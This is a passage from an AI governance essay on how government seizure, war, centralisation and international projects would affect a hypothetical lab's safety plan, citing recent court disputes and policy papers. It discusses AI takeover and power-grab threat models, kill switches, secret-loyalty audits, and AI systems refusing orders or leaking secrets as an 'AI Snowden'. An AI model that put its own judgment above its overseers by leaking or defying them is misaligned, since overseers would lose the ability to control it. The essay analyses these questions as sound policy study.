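If the government took Magma over, the company's safety policy would probably lapse, because such policies describe test results that would make the company stop, and a new owner can choose different criteria. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards to replace these policies in a project that the US government runs directly. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power over decisions such as training a new model. Staff could report dangers through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach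 the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

These safeguards would all be inside the government, so they would work only if Congress defended the board against a president who wanted to move quickly. Outside checks would be weaker. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes policy judgments, and a licensing agency would have to rule on its own government's most important project.

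The government might be able to control Magma without owning it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to one project that other companies could not train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a real example of this pressure. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the military from using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce those terms technically or see directly how the military used the model. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to permit "all lawful uses".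 If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to obtain the model without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label and told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

The courts have disagreed about the label. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon had also made a separate designation under another statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). A company can therefore keep a commitment that a powerful customer opposes, though it may be penalized for doing so. If the Pentagon had successfully used the Defense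 Production Act, Anthropic could not have refused.

A government could also own part of an AI company. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity. The US government already owns stakes in 40 companies, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes bids for control. A 5% stake would not let the government run Magma, but the government would reduce the value of its own shares if it refused Magma a licence.

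A war with China would most damage treaties that rely on inspections, because neither side would let enemy officials into its data centres. Rules that each side enforces by threatening retaliation can last longer. Britain and Germany both held stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. A similar rule for AI would require each side to notice when the other broke it, which is harder with software than with gas.

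War would also shorten the time for testing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour limit would probably have led to a different and much riskier decision. If Magma's tests gave an ambiguous result during a war, commanders would weigh another month of testing against the soldiers they expected to lose during that month.

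Domestic law might hold up better than treaties. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, although he argued that the Korean War required it. That protection depends on judges who will rule against a wartime president and a president who will obey them.

Regulators can lose the power to enforce rules in peacetime too. A 2023 executive order required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, and a new president revoked it in January 2025. Without such rules, Magma can still test its models, but nobody can make it act on a bad result. Liability would last longer than licensing because injured people can sue without a regulator's help. But they usually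 can't sue until the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Security would also suffer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

If an international body held the leading system, a treaty would replace many of the company's commitments and national licences. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts one, modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. Members would need the body's approval to run very large training projects.

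The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to place on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The proposal would also split the encrypted model weights among the founders and give each founder's leaders access to kill switches in the data centres. But half the computing power would be on American soil, and running a model requires assembling its weights. American troops who seized the right data centre might get a working copy before another founder could shut it down. The proposal's author is now more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

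If a small group gained exclusive control of Magma's system, technical safety work would mostly help that group. Strong security would keep out thieves, but also inspectors and anyone trying to end the group's control. Audits for secret loyalties are a safeguard against AI-enabled coups, but they would achieve little if the auditors could report only to the people they suspected.

### Aligned to whom

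A system that does what its operators intend can be perfectly aligned with a tyrant. It might resist every hacker, shut down on command and never lie to its operators. If the operators ordered it to find and arrest their opponents, its reliability would make it more dangerous than a human police force, in which some officers would refuse.

A simple model shows how much the benefit of alignment research depends on who controls the aligned system. Let m be the chance that the system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, and c the chance that the people in control of an aligned system use it to cause one. The total risk is m + (1 − m)c. If m is 20% and c is 10%, the total is 28%, and halving m reduces it to 19%. If c is 60%, halving m reduces the total only from 68% to 64%. Alignment research still lowers the risk, but who controls the system matters much more. At that value of c, someone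 who considered permanent tyranny twice as bad as losing control to AI would have to conclude that solving alignment made things worse.

Developers have to decide what an AI system should do when its instructions conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, developers have to specify how sure the AI must be before it refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power even when those attempts are legal. A ruler who controls the legislature can change what counts as legal, so a promise to allow only lawful uses would then offer little protection.

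Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks relying on an AI system's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he points out that a model in a classified facility gets only the information its operators give it, which often isn't enough to determine whether a task is part of a coup. He also would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own initiative. Military users need predictable systems, so he expects pressure to give them models that refuse fewer requests. The Pentagon's demand that models be available for all lawful uses fits that prediction.

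Barak would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee governments, including legislators, judges, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read classified files that no outside person may see, report only what its rules allow, and then have its memory erased. Officials could not hide wrongdoing from it among a large number of documents.

Barak's argument is strong against AI that leaks secrets but weaker against AI that refuses orders. A system can decline to draw up a list of judges to arrest without revealing anything or understanding the whole plot. Outside monitoring also works only if the government lets the monitors in. A legislature could insist on access while it still controls the budget, but probably not after a small group has taken power. Refusals and outside monitoring would each cover some of the other's failures, and both are much easier to set up before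 that happens.

### One project or several

Governments could stop careless rivals from racing Magma by allowing only one project, but those rivals may also be best able to expose or resist a power grab. This is the main trade-off in deciding how many organisations should build the most advanced AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a single partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments. It contends that private companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions that could affect all of humanity. Concentrating the largest training runs in one place, with several decision-makers, would probably make them safer and harder to misuse.

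Theft is another reason to centralise. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of losing their model weights to thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). A single project would be safer even if extra attacks doubled its risk to 40%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more doubtful about the benefits. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead over China and could use that lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might pool its own resources in response and try harder to steal the model. Pausing might also be politically impossible for a project founded to beat China. Competition between companies also has some good effects, because they examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

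The effect on power is clearer. With only one project, fewer independent experts could discover that someone had given a model a secret loyalty. The public would probably have worse access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the president. Its designers could set a rule letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but the government could repeal that rule once the project was powerful. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good.

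Someone who thinks misaligned AI is much more dangerous than dictatorship might still accept a single project if it made a long pause possible. But they would need good evidence that a single project would slow the race with China, and there is little evidence either way. The forum post *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately presents only the worries about centralisation, but it concedes that decentralised development could make high safety standards harder to maintain.

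Barak describes a choice between control and distribution and thinks the right balance depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, he favours wide access because AI makes it cheaper to fix faulty software and could give a small hospital round-the-clock protection. For biological weapons, refusing dangerous requests can give governments time, which they should use to improve vaccines, disease detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

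If AI turns out badly, Barak expects a "hot mess" of several smaller failures. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist group then uses AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI companies and national security. China begins its own secret project, and eventually one side attacks because it fears its advantage will not last. In this example, the US attempt to control AI helps cause the war. Barak also warns that a pause could protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the states that already had nuclear weapons. But he does not reject a pause, and he praises Plan A for combining one with open research and wide access.

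Barak's employer sells AI to the public, so his case for wide access needs careful examination. Its weakest step is the claim that developers who can make a model safe enough for national security or for training its successor should also be able to make it safe enough to release. A few hundred cleared employees are much easier to watch than a billion users, and one of those users may be enough to start a pandemic. Barak replies that failures in closed projects are easier to miss. This is true, but it supports putting outside inspectors in those projects at least as much as it supports general release.

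### Research questions for four political futures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, organised its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) around four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. The agenda rates the risks of each scenario and lists about 400 research questions.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
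|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development together, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies lead, with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold one another back by threatening to damage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

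The ratings are MIRI's judgments and depend heavily on its view that nobody knows how to align superintelligence. A reader who thought alignment was easy would rate the risk of losing control in a national project much lower, but could still agree with the ratings for war and lock-in.

Sorting the questions this way is useful because a good recommendation in one scenario can be harmful in another, and security is the clearest case. The Light-Touch and national project scenarios both call for the strongest possible protection for model weights. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, security has to keep terrorists out but let rival governments observe and interfere. If Magma became impossible to penetrate, China could no longer rely on stopping it later and might attack sooner.

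Some questions matter in every scenario, such as how much computing power frontier models will need, while others matter mainly in one. For the national project scenario, MIRI asks how the project's leaders would recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous. For the Light-Touch scenario, it asks how governments could reduce racing between companies without taking them over.

MIRI does not expect Light-Touch to last, because it expects governments to want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. It therefore rejects the part of the stability premise that says relations between governments and companies will stay stable. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, less than a year after the agenda, is some evidence for MIRI's view.

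The Halt also depends heavily on political stability. MIRI says it might have to last for decades. If the agreement were as fragile as a typical constitution, it would have only about a one in three chance of lasting thirty years. MIRI hopes a treaty with the same obligations for everyone would be hard to abuse, but the treaty would also have to survive changes of government in every country with enough chips to break it.

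### Problems that can wait and problems that can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for aligned superintelligence to help solve, if people succeed in building it. Advanced nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences will probably arrive late, so most work on them can wait until AI can do it better, though a few people should learn about them now. Governments can also deliberately postpone a problem, for example by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until they have had time to think.

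Other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a human power grab to become possible earlier than an AI takeover, because people who already run a government or company have a head start. If a power grab succeeded, nobody else could use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new rulers would control the superintelligence.

Some opportunities also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Presidents and chief executives often serve for several years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space around 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost sixty years.

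The strongest reason to act early is that rivals do not yet know who will win. Suppose one country can choose between a 20% chance of controlling all the resources that superintelligence makes available and a guaranteed 20% share. If controlling everything is worth 1 and the value of resources grows with their square root, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. Both sides might accept such a bargain beforehand, but not once one of them had won. The winner might also break its promise, as it might under the sharing scheme that Bostrom and colleagues proposed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help to enforce the agreement, for instance by verifiably limiting each side's automated forces, but nobody has shown that this would work.

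People who leave a problem until later assume that institutions will still be able to use AI's advice and willing to act for the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keep advanced AI available to many groups, and make it easier for civil servants to use. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed sign, officials might keep waiting because no single advance seems large enough to justify acting.

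### The case for assuming stability

Analysts can alter Magma's story only because the original has a fixed political background. Five changes that may or may not happen give 32 possible worlds. Studying the familiar world and then each change by itself takes only six analyses. This misses combinations, such as a wartime takeover of Magma, but analysts can add the most likely ones without working through all 32 worlds.

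A short transition also makes stability more likely. Even at the rate at which typical constitutions are replaced, the chance of one lasting two years is about 93%. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster technology would not speed up elections, court cases or human thought to the same degree. They compare this to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If AI went from matching researchers to superintelligence in a year, most countries would probably still have the same constitution at the end of that year.

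This is a good defence of assuming that constitutions and election dates will stay the same, but it is much weaker on the question of who makes decisions. Officials who keep their posts may lose control of events because they can't keep up, and a president can use existing powers quickly. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth's ultimatum. Even the shortest delay in the nearcast, six months, would give the government plenty of time to demand control of Magma's system.

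Nearcasters could assume that Congress, the courts and the Chinese Communist Party stay in place and still vary who runs Magma. They could work through its safety plan first with the company's own managers in charge, then with officials who want a usable weapon before the next election. If the plan depends on Magma's freedom to delay deployment, it may fail in the second case even though the laws and institutions are the same.
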